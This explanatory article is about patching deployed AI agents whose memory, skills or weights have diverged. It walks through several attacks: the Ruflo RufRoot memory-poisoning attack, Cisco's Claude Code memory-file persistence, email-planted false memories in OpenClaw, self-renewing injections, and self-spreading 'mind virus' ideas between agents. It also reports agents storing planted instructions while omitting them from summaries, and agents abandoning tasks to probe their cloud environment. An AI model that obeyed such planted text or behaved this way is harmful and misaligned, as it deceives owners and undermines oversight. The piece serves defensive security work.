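# Patching deployed AI agents that may have changed themselves

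## What is a deployed agent made of, and which parts can it change?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Agents answer email, write programs and carry out tasks on the web, and some work for the same owner for months. Like other software, they contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an outsider can use to make a program do something its owner never allowed. The usual remedy is a patch, or fix. The maker corrects the program, gives the corrected release a new version number and distributes it to the fleet, which is all the copies that one maker or operator is responsible for. After that, an administrator who sees the new version number on a machine assumes the flaw is gone without inspecting the program.

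The shortcut works as long as copies with the same number behave alike. It is less reliable for agents, because a copy (one installed agent, with its own files, settings and history) can make lasting changes to itself, which engineers call self-modification. These changes lead to divergence, the differences that build up between copies that began identical. The amount of divergence depends on which parts of an agent can change and who can change them.

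### The layers of one copy

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a fairly typical deployed agent. Its owner installs it on an ordinary computer and talks to it through Telegram, Discord or a similar service. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) reports more than 220,000 installations. The model, such as Claude or Gemini, usually runs on its provider's servers. The rest is stored on the owner's disk, including the harness, which is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

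OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of the project's documentation, lists where the other parts are stored. A folder called the workspace holds plain text files for operating rules, a persona, a profile of the owner, long-term memory and daily logs. It can also hold skills, which are stored instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a kind of task. A second folder, outside the workspace, holds the settings, the credentials for models and chat services, and databases of transcripts and search indexes. The layers of such a copy compare roughly as follows.

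| Layer | Who can write to it | Who can see a change | Does a maker's patch normally reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's provider; the owner, if the weights are on the owner's disk | Nobody directly; only behaviour gives it away | Only when the provider changes the model |
| Harness code | The harness maker; the owner; an agent with unrestricted file access | Anyone who compares the files with the official release | Yes |
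| Settings | The owner; an agent with unrestricted file access | The owner | In part: repair tools convert outdated settings |
| System instructions | The maker (starter text), the owner, often the agent | The owner, by reading the files | Rarely, once the files exist |
| Skills | The maker, the owner, the agent, and outsiders who publish skills for download | The owner, in the files or a change list | The maker's own skills, yes; the agent's, no |
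| Memory files and databases | The agent and the owner; outsiders indirectly, through text the agent reads | The owner can read the entries but not their effect | No |
| Credentials | The owner and the services that issue them | The owner and those services | No |

Makers deliberately leave the text files alone, because an owner who has spent weeks shaping an assistant would not want it reset. OpenClaw creates starter files only where they are missing. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the company's Hermes Agent, a comparable assistant, never overwrites an existing persona file.

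An agent's write permissions depend partly on its owner's settings, so a table can only approximate them. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* (May 2026 version) warns that the workspace is only the default working folder, so the agent's tools can reach other files on the machine unless the owner turns on isolation. An agent with that access could edit its own settings or even its harness. Owners can also remove permissions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran thirteen OpenClaw agents and denied each one write access to its own persona file to try to keep its personality from drifting.

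Skills differ from memory in a way that matters for security. Wang and colleagues point out that a script inside a skill can run directly on the machine without the model examining it, while a memory or persona file has an effect only through the model that reads it.

The table's visibility column rarely lists the maker of a locally installed harness, because these files are on someone else's disk. The maker does not know what they contain unless the software reports them or the owner shares them.

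### Where the parts run

When an agent runs wholly on its maker's servers, the maker can replace the harness for every user in one operation, and the model too if it controls the model. Stored memory still differs between users, but the maker holds all of it.

An OpenClaw agent usually consists of a local harness that calls a hosted model. The harness maker patches the code and the model provider changes the model, each on its own schedule, so a copy's behaviour can change while its harness version stays the same. Two copies on the same harness version may also call different models because their owners chose different settings.

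The owner of a fully self-hosted agent has downloaded the weights as well, so no provider can correct them remotely. A flaw in the model stays until the owner installs another model. The owner, or a training program the owner runs, can now alter the weights.

### The agent as a changing state

A short formula captures the simplest case. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write the state of an agent as S = (θ, M). S is everything that determines how the agent behaves. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, which are its weights, and M stands for its external memory. Let C(j) be session number j, a conversation made up of prompts and responses. In an agent that learns only through memory, θ stays fixed and the memory changes between sessions:

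M(j+1) = F(M(j), C(j))

F is the procedure that turns the old memory and the latest conversation into the new memory, M. Two copies of an agent may have exactly the same θ and F, but after a month with different owners, their M differs because they have had different conversations.

M combines parts of the agent that an engineer would want to treat separately. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state into model parameters, text that conditions the model (prompts, memories, user profiles), tools and skills, and the architecture that runs them all. It calls an agent "self-evolving" only if some signal of success guides the changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent itself decides when and what to change. An agent that simply appends every conversation to its memory does not qualify. This exclusion makes little difference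 for patching, because two copies of such an agent also become different as they store different conversations.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a finer picture with five layers: pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities; post-training, which shapes its manners and refusals; the self-narrative, meaning persona files and role instructions; memory; and weight changes made after deployment. The whole state at time t is x(t), and it develops by the rule

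x(t+1) = M(x(t), u(t), e(t), a(t))

Here u(t) is the task that arrives from outside, e(t) is feedback from the environment or the running software, and a(t) is the action the agent takes. M now stands for the mutation operator, the combined effect of every mechanism that can alter the agent's state, rather than for memory. The formula means that the agent's next state depends on its present state, the task, the feedback and the agent's action.

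Tallam treats harness code, the program around the model, as part of M and not as one of the five layers. M also includes the memory system and any review loop. A patch to the harness therefore replaces M but leaves x(t) unchanged, so the corrected rule continues from the state that the faulty rule helped produce.

### Changes that are hard to see

Tallam's main argument is that an overseer only ever sees part of the agent's full state, x(t), through some of its files, logs and behaviour. Persona files are easy to read, compare and restore. Memory is harder, because a reviewer can see what an agent stored without knowing how strongly each entry will influence a later decision. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about changed weights except by observing the agent's behaviour. Problems arise when the full state drifts faster than the visible part. Tallam expects this to happen through many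 small updates that are each reasonable on their own but that nobody approved as a whole.

To compare the layers, Tallam gives each a "governance load":

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is the rate at which the layer changes, c is its influence on later behaviour, r is how easily a change can be reversed, and o is how easily a change can be observed. All four run from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant (0.05) that keeps the fraction finite. Tallam picked the example values by hand. With these values, the self-narrative changes most often but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read it and undo changes to it. Memory scores 0.61 and weight changes score 0.90. These scores illustrate the formula and don't measure any real system, though their ordering is plausible.

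Tallam also ran a small experiment on restoring only the visible layer. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured short, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories from a user who kept asking for speed, then restored the original description and kept the memories. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, one of them about rolling out an urgent security patch. On a scale from 1 to 7, the answers scored 2.0 for decisive style before the changes, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). The match between the agent's answers and its current self-description fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

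Tallam concedes that this evidence is thin, since it comes from one family of models and five tasks. The simulated user had also told the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness, so an agent that stayed brisk after the restoration was partly just obeying its user. No test condition built up the same memories under the original description, so the experiment can't be used to separate the influence of the edited file from that of the user's requests. Either way, the practical finding for someone repairing an agent is that restoring the file's original wording did not restore the original behaviour.

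### How often agents change themselves

The two assistants described here now routinely write their own memories and skills. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes its current memory system, which prompts the agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation. A scheduled background process called dreaming also promotes selected notes into long-term memory. Both features are on by default, as is skill writing. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* explains that after a conversation has run through ten model steps, a background review may create or revise one skill. Most reviews change nothing, but any change takes effect at once, and the owner can undo it from a notice in the control panel. Notices in the chat channel are off by default, so an owner who only uses Telegram may never learn that the agent has rewritten one of its procedures.

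These defaults are recent. In June 2026, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* still described that process as something owners had to switch on, and its *Skill Workshop* described autonomous learning as off by default, with changes held as proposals awaiting approval. By late November both defaults had been reversed, so published descriptions quickly go out of date. Lin and colleagues, who tested a June release, classed OpenClaw as a system that learns only through optional, gated plug-ins, and contrasted it with Hermes, where learning is built in. That contrast has largely gone. In Hermes the agent keeps its own notes and its profile of the owner, and it can create, edit or delete any skill without asking unless the owner turns on an approval step, as Nous Research's *Skills System* explains.

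Agents that can write to their own memory do not always store anything useful. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave agents a stream of 200 visual puzzles drawn from 25 types, told them that the types would recur, and examined what they kept. With the model GPT-6 Luna, OpenClaw promoted nothing to long-term memory. Hermes loaded its skills each time a puzzle type returned, but they contained general advice that saved no effort. When the researchers told the agents to write, test and store a small program for every type, OpenClaw, Hermes and a third harness cut their spending on hints and wrong answers by 62 to 72 per cent on new puzzles of familiar types. Abstract puzzles involve no owner whose habits and preferences an agent could record, so the first result probably understates how much agents store in daily use. Still, the two results suggest that copies of the same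 release will diverge unevenly, with some storing almost nothing and others holding a library of working programs because their owners asked for one.

Lasting changes to weights are rarer, and people, not agents, have made most of them. In the same study, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make the downloadable model Qwen3.5-9B imitate a stronger one. The adapter cut spending by 57 per cent on familiar puzzle types and by 29 per cent on new types, where written notes brought no measurable gain. Lenton and colleagues expect future agents to move what they learn into their weights. If they are right, more changes will occur in the weights, which Tallam considers the hardest layer to inspect.

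Agents that rewrite their own program code remain mainly research systems. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that accepts a change to itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced proof with testing. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it started from one simple coding agent that could only run commands and edit files. The agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system tests each new version and adds it to an archive, from which it picks the next agents to modify. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) collects the published results. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20 to 50 per cent on a set of real software repairs, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which edits its entire codebase, went from 17 to 53 per cent on another. Two successors, the Huxley-Gödel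 Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine, reached 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a 60-task set, but they used different underlying models, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

All of these run on benchmarks under a researcher's control, and each new version is tested before it can become the final agent. Live-SWE-Agent is closer to ordinary use because it changes its own tools while working on a task (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). The products are not designed to go that far. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, describes Hermes and OpenClaw as adapting from one run to the next but concludes that this does not yet amount to general self-redesign.

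### What a version number covers

A maker planning a patch in late 2026 can therefore expect most copies to be running the harness code it shipped, but it can't assume their learned state is unchanged. Learned state is everything a copy has written for its own later use, which means memories, skills, notes and, occasionally, tuned weights. The version number OpenClaw 2026.9.7 identifies only a release of the harness and the skills packaged with it, not the hosted model a copy uses, the rules in its instruction files, or anything it has learned since installation.

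The version number can be misleading even about the maker's own material. When two skills in OpenClaw share a name, the one in the workspace takes precedence over the one that came with the release. A maker may fix a faulty packaged skill and successfully install the update under a new version number, but any copy of the agent with an older skill of the same name in its workspace will keep using the older skill.

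## Why can an agent still misbehave after its software is fixed?

A patch replaces files that the maker wrote, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on files that the maker never sees. A copy of the agent can therefore install every update on time and still do what its maker wanted to stop, for example because an outdated skill overrides the corrected one.

An agent can still misbehave after its software is fixed for two reasons. An outsider may have exploited the flaw while it was open and left a planted instruction, which is text in learned state that the agent later treats as its own. Or the agent's own learning may have gradually changed its behavior, without any attack, in ways that neither its maker nor its owner intended. Researchers usually call this drift. Anyone repairing a copy needs to know which has happened, because a planted instruction has an author, an arrival date and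 often wording that an investigator can search for, while drift comes from many entries, most of them harmless and some useful. Planted instructions account for the best-documented product cases of 2026, whereas the evidence for drift comes mainly from experiments.

### Ruflo's learning store

Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, is an open-source program that coordinates teams of agents built on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, it supports up to 100 agents working on shared tasks, with a long-term memory they use to recall earlier work. Callahan (2026) reports about one million active users in *RufRoot*. Many organisations run Ruflo on their own servers.

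Ruflo's agents reach their tools through one component, the MCP bridge. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to other software.) The bridge gave access to 233 tools, including ones for running commands, managing agents, changing databases and storing memories. In the default installation, it accepted requests from any network the machine was connected to and never checked who had sent them. Mote points out in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that a firewall could still keep outsiders out. Where no firewall blocked them, outsiders could use a single request to run commands inside the container, the enclosed environment that holds the software.

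Noma Labs, a security company's research team, reported the flaw to the project on 30 June 2026 and named it RufRoot. Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, merged a fix within hours, and SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that the fixed version was released within a day. The project published its advisory on 1 July. The flaw's CVE record, its entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, followed on 9 July. That record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), rates the severity of CVE-2026-59726 at the maximum of 10 and lists every version before 3.16.3 as affected. Noma described its full attack on 29 July. According to the vulnerability tracker OffSeq (2026), a ready-made attack program appeared in Exploit-DB, a public collection of such programs, 125 days after disclosure, which would be about 11 November.

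The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record on 9 July. CISA listed no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. The evidence about lasting damage therefore comes from Noma's demonstration rather than from an investigation of a victim.

Noma attacked a default Ruflo installation on a rented cloud server in eight automated steps, which included running commands, copying the owner's keys for AI services and stealing stored conversations. In one step, the researchers added an entry to AgentDB, the store of learned "patterns" that Ruflo's agents consult in later sessions. They made the entry look like a company compliance policy requiring agents to include a web address of the attacker's choosing in every deployment script they wrote. Deployment scripts install software on other machines, so the planted entry could harm servers that had never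 run Ruflo.

Version 3.16.3 closes the route that Noma used. By default, the bridge now accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, and it can't be opened to the network unless the operator has set an access token. The tool for running commands is off until an operator enables it. The conversation database requires a login, and the container's file system is read-only. These changes don't affect entries already in AgentDB, which is meant to carry what the agents have learned from one session to the next. Callahan reports that AgentDB keeps its entries across updates, and Mote quotes the project's guidance: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

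The guidance therefore asks operators who were exposed to upgrade, close the two open network ports, replace their AI service keys, check the conversation database for tampering, and remove poisoned entries from the pattern store. Noma also recommends rebuilding the containers from a clean image. A rebuild removes any backdoor in the program files, and new keys lock out anyone who copied the old ones, but only cleaning the pattern store deals with what the agents have learned.

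That review is probably the hardest step. Mote, who writes for Synack, a company that sells security testing, warns that an agent may have summarised a malicious entry, duplicated it or merged it into another pattern. Even after a long search, a team may be unable to show that it has found everything. Mote would prefer a clean rebuild whenever the memory's integrity is in doubt, but also thinks that organisations can't rebuild a whole system every time such doubts arise.

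MITRE's record and NIST's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, both list poisoned patterns among the possible effects and state that version 3.16.3 fixes the issue. The upgrade does fix the missing authentication, but it doesn't remove anything that already came in through the flaw, and an administrator who reads only the catalogue entry could easily miss that.

Persistent memory tampering seems only partly new, though SC Media calls it a new class of risk. Intruders have long left things behind that a patch does not remove, such as firmware implants, and security teams already know they may have to rebuild a server after a break-in. The new difficulty is recognising what the intruder left. A backdoor is a program that has to open a connection or start a process at some point, whereas the entry in AgentDB was a sentence about company policy, stored among similar sentences,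 and did nothing until a model read it.

### Claude Code's memory files

Noma's attack needed an open network service, but Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco achieved similar persistence in Claude Code through an ordinary software installation. Claude Code keeps notes about a user's preferences and past decisions in memory files, some in the user's home directory and some for individual projects. In the version Habler and Chang tested, the first 200 lines of these files went directly into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything the user types, so the model treated those lines as rules the user had written.

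In the demonstration, the user asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar code repository. Claude Code offered to install the packages it needed, and the user agreed. One package contained a script that ran automatically on installation, which the package manager allows because many legitimate packages need it. The script made three changes outside the repository, so deleting the repository would not have undone them. It overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It changed a global setting so that a command ran before each prompt and fed its output to the model. It also edited the startup file of the user's command line so that memory loading came back on at every launch, even if the user had turned it off.

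Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted false security advice and asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. Claude Code recommended putting the key in a source file that everyone working on the project would receive, and offered to set this up itself. It advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning. Both demonstrations used a real product, but Cisco gives no success rate for them.

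Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50, so text in a memory file no longer has the same authority as the model's core instructions. Cisco considers this a significant reduction of the risk. The change affects how Claude Code reads memory, but Cisco does not mention any step that deletes planted text, restores the global setting or repairs the startup file. The altered setting is the most worrying of the three, because its output reached the model by a route that did not depend on the memory files. A user who updated after such an attack should assume that all three changes are still on disk until someone removes them.

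Anthropic also told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, so it intentionally lets any script running under the user's account change settings and memories. It added that the attack requires the user to work with an untrusted repository, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they bring in.

A good argument for this position is that a malicious script running under someone's account can already read that person's files, steal passwords and alter source code, so locking the memory files would prevent little of the damage. Owners also want their own scripts to be able to edit an agent's notes. But a user who approves the installation of a package has not knowingly approved new standing instructions for an assistant, and someone cleaning up after ordinary malware would have little reason to look in a file of notes about coding style. The position also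 complicates patching. If every change made under the user's account is legitimate by design, an updater has no basis for reversing one, since a memory file looks the same whether the owner or a script edited it.

### Planting through ordinary reading

An outsider may not need to run any code on the machine to plant a "memory" in an agent. *Zombie Agents* considered this route, and *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) demonstrates it on a real installation of OpenClaw, running on Codex with the model GPT-5.4. The researchers set up a test mailbox with four unread emails. Three were routine, and the fourth contained the "memory" they wanted to plant, written to look like a note the owner had sent to themselves. The owner then asked the agent, through Discord, to check the mail and summarise anything important.

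The agent wrote the false memory into its permanent profile of the owner and left that email out of its summary. Discord displays an agent's messages but not its use of tools, so the owner saw no sign of the change. Only the session transcript, a log on the machine, recorded it. The researchers chose this one successful run as an illustration, so it shows that the route works on real software but doesn't show how often. A later release could make the agent more careful about storing things from email, but the profile would still contain the false entry.

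Researchers tested Claude Code and Codex in an artificial workspace, using two models from each maker (the newest were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5), and found it difficult to make either agent overwrite its own memory files through untrusted outside content. When an attacker's instructions were already in the files, however, they could influence both the current session and later ones, although the results varied a great deal with the product, the model and the attacker's goal. Most fixes to memory make it harder to write to, so they strengthen a defense that may already be fairly strong and do little for a copy of the agent that picked up an instruction before the fix arrived.

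Another case, from August 2026, involved the model rather than the agent's memory. NVIDIA patched a high-severity flaw, CVE-2026-65105, in NemoClaw, its software for running OpenClaw agents. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models on a user's own machine, and to persistently poison the model's behaviour. An update to NemoClaw can stop attackers from reaching Ollama through the flaw, but Ollama is a separate program with its own files, and there is no obvious reason the update would also restore a model that someone had already altered.

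### How long a planted instruction lasts

Memory changes all the time, so a planted instruction might simply disappear as new material arrives. Yang and colleagues tested this with two common designs. A sliding-window memory keeps recent text up to a fixed length and drops the oldest:

M(j+1) = Truncate(M(j) ⊕ C(j), L)

M and C again stand for memory and conversation, ⊕ means the agent appends the new text, and L is the length limit. Anything planted should drop out of the window once enough new text follows it.

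A retrieval memory keeps its entries in a database D and never needs to drop any. For each request q, the agent reads only a small selection:

m = TopK(D, q)

The database returns only the K entries closest in meaning to the request, so an instruction that arrived during a shopping task should stay unread when the owner later asks about flights. A sliding window drops older text. The researchers wrote planted text to get around both obstacles. For the sliding window, the text sent the agent back to the attacker's web page before every action, so that a new copy kept entering the window. For the database, they worded the text to resemble many unrelated requests.

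The researchers built web agents that could search, read pages and run commands, using the models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the exposure phase, the agents carried out tasks that led them to the attacker's page, with three tasks for the sliding window and 300 for a database of 3,000 entries. The agents then did 20 unrelated tasks, and the researchers counted how often the agents carried out the planted command. The researchers ran everything three times and compared their method with four standard forms of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page) that had no special means of persisting.

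The standard injections vanished from the sliding window once it filled up, while the self-renewing text was present at every step. In the database, the researchers' method left about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for the standard injections. When the agent fetched 50 entries for an unrelated task, around 23 were planted.

These figures come from simulated agents under heavy exposure. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single contact with hostile content can influence an agent's later behaviour, but their measurements used three contacts or 300, and they support the single-contact claim with two invented scenarios, a medical assistant and a shopping assistant. The sliding-window result also depends on someone else's web page, which database entries do not. If the host took the page down, the agent could no longer refresh the instruction, which would presumably drop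 out of the window in time.

The researchers did not patch their agents between the two phases, so they measured how well normal memory turnover removes planted text. A patch that does not change memory cannot be expected to remove more.

They tested three additions to the agent's prompt, the sort of change a maker might send out quickly. One repeated the user's task after the retrieved memory. Another warned that malicious users might try to change the task. The third placed the web content between special symbols and told the model never to obey anything inside them, but left the retrieved memory outside the symbols. With each addition, the planted command still succeeded in more than 60 per cent of rounds, a drop of only about 10 to 15 percentage points.

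### Instructions that pass between agents

Removing an instruction from one copy of an agent may not help for long if that copy works alongside others that still carry the instruction. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that spread because each agent that adopts one passes it on to others.

In the main simulation, six agents shared a coding project and a workspace. Each had 30 turns, its own memory file and a tool for sending private messages. One agent could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it a belief and a drive to spread it. The belief was about AI welfare, protecting whales, the supremacy of one country, or the supremacy of AI over humans. To find wording that spread well, the researchers had another language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the starting prompt over many generations and kept the most effective versions.

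The researchers judged whether an agent was infected by what it wrote in its memory. At the end of each run, they told the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one last turn to make notes. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the idea, counted as infection. This threshold is strict, and memory is the right thing to measure when studying persistence. But agents may write down more than usual when told they are about to lose their context, so the rates might be lower in an ordinary project.

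The harmful ideas spread less well than the benign ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were all susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Haiku 4.5 did adopt the idea of protecting whales. In one run, its agents started a project to preserve whale acoustics and recorded it in their memory files. In an AI-supremacy run, the agents abandoned their task, began probing their cloud environment and noted in memory that they belonged to a "sovereign network". Adoption was much lower when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

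Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a chain of agents that met briefly and lost their context between sessions. Ideas survived there too, because the agents had written them into memory and configuration files along with instructions to copy them onward. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible to these ideas. The researchers consider the danger real but currently limited, because the ideas take a lot of work to construct and fail with many models and configurations.

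The order in which an operator cleans a team of agents could therefore matter. If only half the agents have clean memories, the infected half can reinfect them through ordinary messages. In the study, adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to the system prompt made agents almost completely immune, and a maker can often change the system prompt through a normal update. But those agents received the warning before they encountered the idea. An agent that reads the idea in its own notes, apparently in its own words, may respond differently.

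### Drift without an attacker

Shao, Ren and colleagues named harmful drift "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). Yang and colleagues cite that paper as showing that continual adaptation can create new risks even when nobody is attacking. Tallam's experiment with a restored self-description also involved no attacker, since its simulated user was only in a hurry and meant no harm.

A flaw in the software can also cause drift with no outsider involved. Suppose a harness has a bug that reports some failed security checks as passed. Over several months, an agent notices that a certain shortcut always passes and saves it as a skill. The maker then fixes the bug, so later reports are accurate, but the skill remains. If the skill includes skipping the check for this kind of task, the agent will never get a report showing that the shortcut fails. This copy continues to behave as if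 the bug were still present, while another copy of the same release that never encountered such a task would be unaffected.

Repairing drift requires a different kind of investigation. After an incident like Ruflo's, an operator can work out when the bridge was open to the network and start with the entries from that period. Drift has no such starting point. An auditor who reads the entries one by one may approve each of them, as the owner may well have done at the time, because the problem is how they combine.

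The model that reads an agent's memory can also change. Mote lists a move to a new model among the events that should prompt a new security test, because it changes the agent's behaviour. The new model might treat an old note as a firm rule when the previous model treated it as a loose preference. A provider can therefore release an improved hosted model to everyone and still make some copies of an agent behave worse because of what those copies have stored.

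Planting and drift are sometimes hard to tell apart. When an agent condenses its experience into lessons, it also rewrites any planted instruction, which may then look like a lesson the agent worked out itself. Yang and colleagues found that rewriting removed most planted instructions, but some became permanent rules. By then, the wording and record of origin that would have shown they came from an outsider could be gone.

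Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that self-spreading ideas could also arise without anyone designing them. Their own examples do not show this, because they deliberately selected wording for its ability to spread. But they noticed that the successful versions kept returning to the same themes, such as consciousness, persistence and resonance, largely regardless of the message. This might mean that models already associate those themes with spreading an idea, which would make it somewhat more likely for such an idea to arise by accident.

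### Would better models or weaker memory be enough?

There are reasons to think this problem will shrink. Yang and colleagues tested two fast, inexpensive models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the attack success rates they measured are probably too high for the best agents of late 2026. The more capable models in the mind-virus study tended to resist harmful ideas, though the researchers caution that the models differ in other ways too. Memory design also makes a large difference. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the planted command succeeded in about 77 per cent of rounds when agents stored their history word for word, about 12 per cent when they stored reflections on their experience, and between 3 and 15 per cent when they stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues don't accept this as a defence, because an agent that runs an attacker's command in 15 per cent of cases is still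 unsafe, but the reduction is much larger than any of their prompt warnings achieved.

Better models and lower-authority memory also work on old entries. A fix that blocks unauthorised writing protects a copy of the agent only from the day the fix is installed. A model that is less likely to follow instructions in its notes, or a harness that presents those notes as information and not as rules, weakens every planted instruction already in the fleet, including those no one has found. Anthropic's change to Claude Code is of this kind, which counts in its favour even though it left the files on disk.

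How well an agent resists planted text depends on what the text looks like. GPT-5.4 was immune to the idea of AI supremacy in the simulated coding team, but in OpenClaw it saved a false memory from a forged email. A call for machines to dominate humans is easy to recognise as harmful. The forged email looked like a reminder, Noma's entry like a compliance policy, and Cisco's planted advice like a project requirement, all of which an agent is supposed to follow. If a maker gave memory so little authority that such entries had no effect, the planted ones would be harmless, but the owner would have to explain everything again in each session.

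A fix also doesn't reach every copy at once. Someone who runs downloaded weights keeps the old model until they replace it, and a copy that no longer receives harness updates will keep presenting its memory to the model in the old way. Yang and colleagues recommend that makers record where each memory entry came from, separate outside text from instructions both when the agent stores it and when it reads it back, and check any tool use that a retrieved memory has influenced. An agent that started keeping such records today would still have no reliable record of where its earlier entries came from.

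## What do update programs do with parts the agent has changed?

A patch reaches a copy of the agent through an updater, the program that fetches and installs patches. If a file the updater is about to replace has changed since the maker shipped it, the updater can do one of four things. It can overwrite the file, which installs the fix but loses the local change. It can keep the local file and skip the fix. It can try to merge the two versions, or it can stop and leave the decision to a person.

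Operating system developers faced this choice long before agent developers did, and the updaters of Hermes Agent and OpenClaw use many of the same methods. Those methods work less well when the agent itself made the change, perhaps without its owner knowing.

### Edited configuration files in Debian

The package manager for Debian Linux, dpkg, has long stored a hash of each configuration file it installs. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so any edit to the file gives a different hash.) Debian's *Configuration file handling (from old Packaging Manual)* explains that at the next upgrade, dpkg checks both the owner's current file and the maker's new one against the stored hash. If only the owner or only the maker has changed the file, dpkg uses the changed version. If both have, it prompts the owner to choose what to do.

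When dpkg prompts the owner to choose between the current version of a changed file and the new one, the default is to keep the current file, according to Hertzog (2010), a Debian developer. Whichever version the owner picks, dpkg saves the other under a different name. The prompt describes the file as "Modified (by you or by a script) since installation", and Debian's *Bug#1118188* (2025) quotes the same wording. Debian's developers evidently knew that a local edit may not come from a person, but dpkg treats edits by people and scripts the same way.

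Some packages divide a single file instead. In Debian's *Configuration files, local changes, and "managed section" markers* (2023), a user describes an upgrade that removed some of their changes to a configuration file. The user first thought this was a gross violation of Debian's policy, then found that the file had markers around a "managed section". The upgrade may rewrite only the text between the markers. An agent's maker could divide a skill in the same way, with one part for the maker and one for the agent, as long as the agent changed only its own part.

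Debian takes this care only with configuration files. An upgrade replaces the program itself without prompting the owner, so a fix to the code is normally installed even if the owner has changed the settings. A skill is harder to classify because it can record an owner's preferences, as a configuration file does, but also contains the procedure the agent follows, which may well contain the flaw.

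### Divergence, convergence and congruence

In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) pointed out that a computer that installs its own upgrades runs self-modifying code, because the upgrade tool can change the system it depends on.

"Why Order Matters" describes three ways of managing many machines. Under divergence, machines drift away from an agreed baseline, for example because administrators make changes by hand or two automatic tools work on the same machine. Under convergence, a tool repeatedly checks a chosen set of files, repairs those that don't match, and leaves all other files unmanaged. Under congruence, each machine matches a complete written description of its disk, because all machines of the same kind receive the same changes in the same order. If a congruent machine departs from its description, the administrator treats this like a security breach, corrects the cause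 and rebuilds the machine.

Traugott and Brown predict that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is always to apply the same changes to both in the same order. Their description of a disk leaves out user data. That is reasonable for documents and spreadsheets, but an agent's memories and skills are user data that determine what it does, so an agent that learns can't be kept identical to another as a whole. A maker could still keep the harness identical across machines and let only the learned state differ.

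### Hermes Agent's source code

Owners who install Hermes from source get its full code, managed by Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Nous Research's *Updating & Uninstalling* describes what an update does if the owner or the agent has edited that code.

The updater first saves a snapshot of settings, credentials and scheduled jobs. It sets aside any source edits that haven't been committed (recorded in Git) and updates the code to the newest release. It then checks that nine essential files have valid syntax and returns to the previous code if any of them doesn't. Finally, it prepares the libraries the program needs and restarts the agent's connections to chat services. What happens to a local change depends on its type and on how the update was started.

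| Local change | What the Hermes updater does |
|---|---|
| Uncommitted source edits, update started in a terminal | Sets them aside, updates, then asks whether to restore them |
| Uncommitted source edits, update started from a chat | Sets them aside, updates, then restores them unless they conflict with the new code |
| Uncommitted source edits, update started in the desktop app | Sets them aside and leaves them there; the log gives the command for restoring them |
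| Edits committed to the main line of code | Replaces them with the official code and saves the old version as a backup for up to 30 days |
| Edits committed to a separate branch | Switches to the official code or, if the owner has chosen this, merges the new code into the branch and stops if there is a conflict |
| Uncommitted edits on a separate branch | Skips the code update and prints a warning |
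| Edited or deleted bundled skill | Keeps the edit or deletion |
| Memory files | Leaves them alone |

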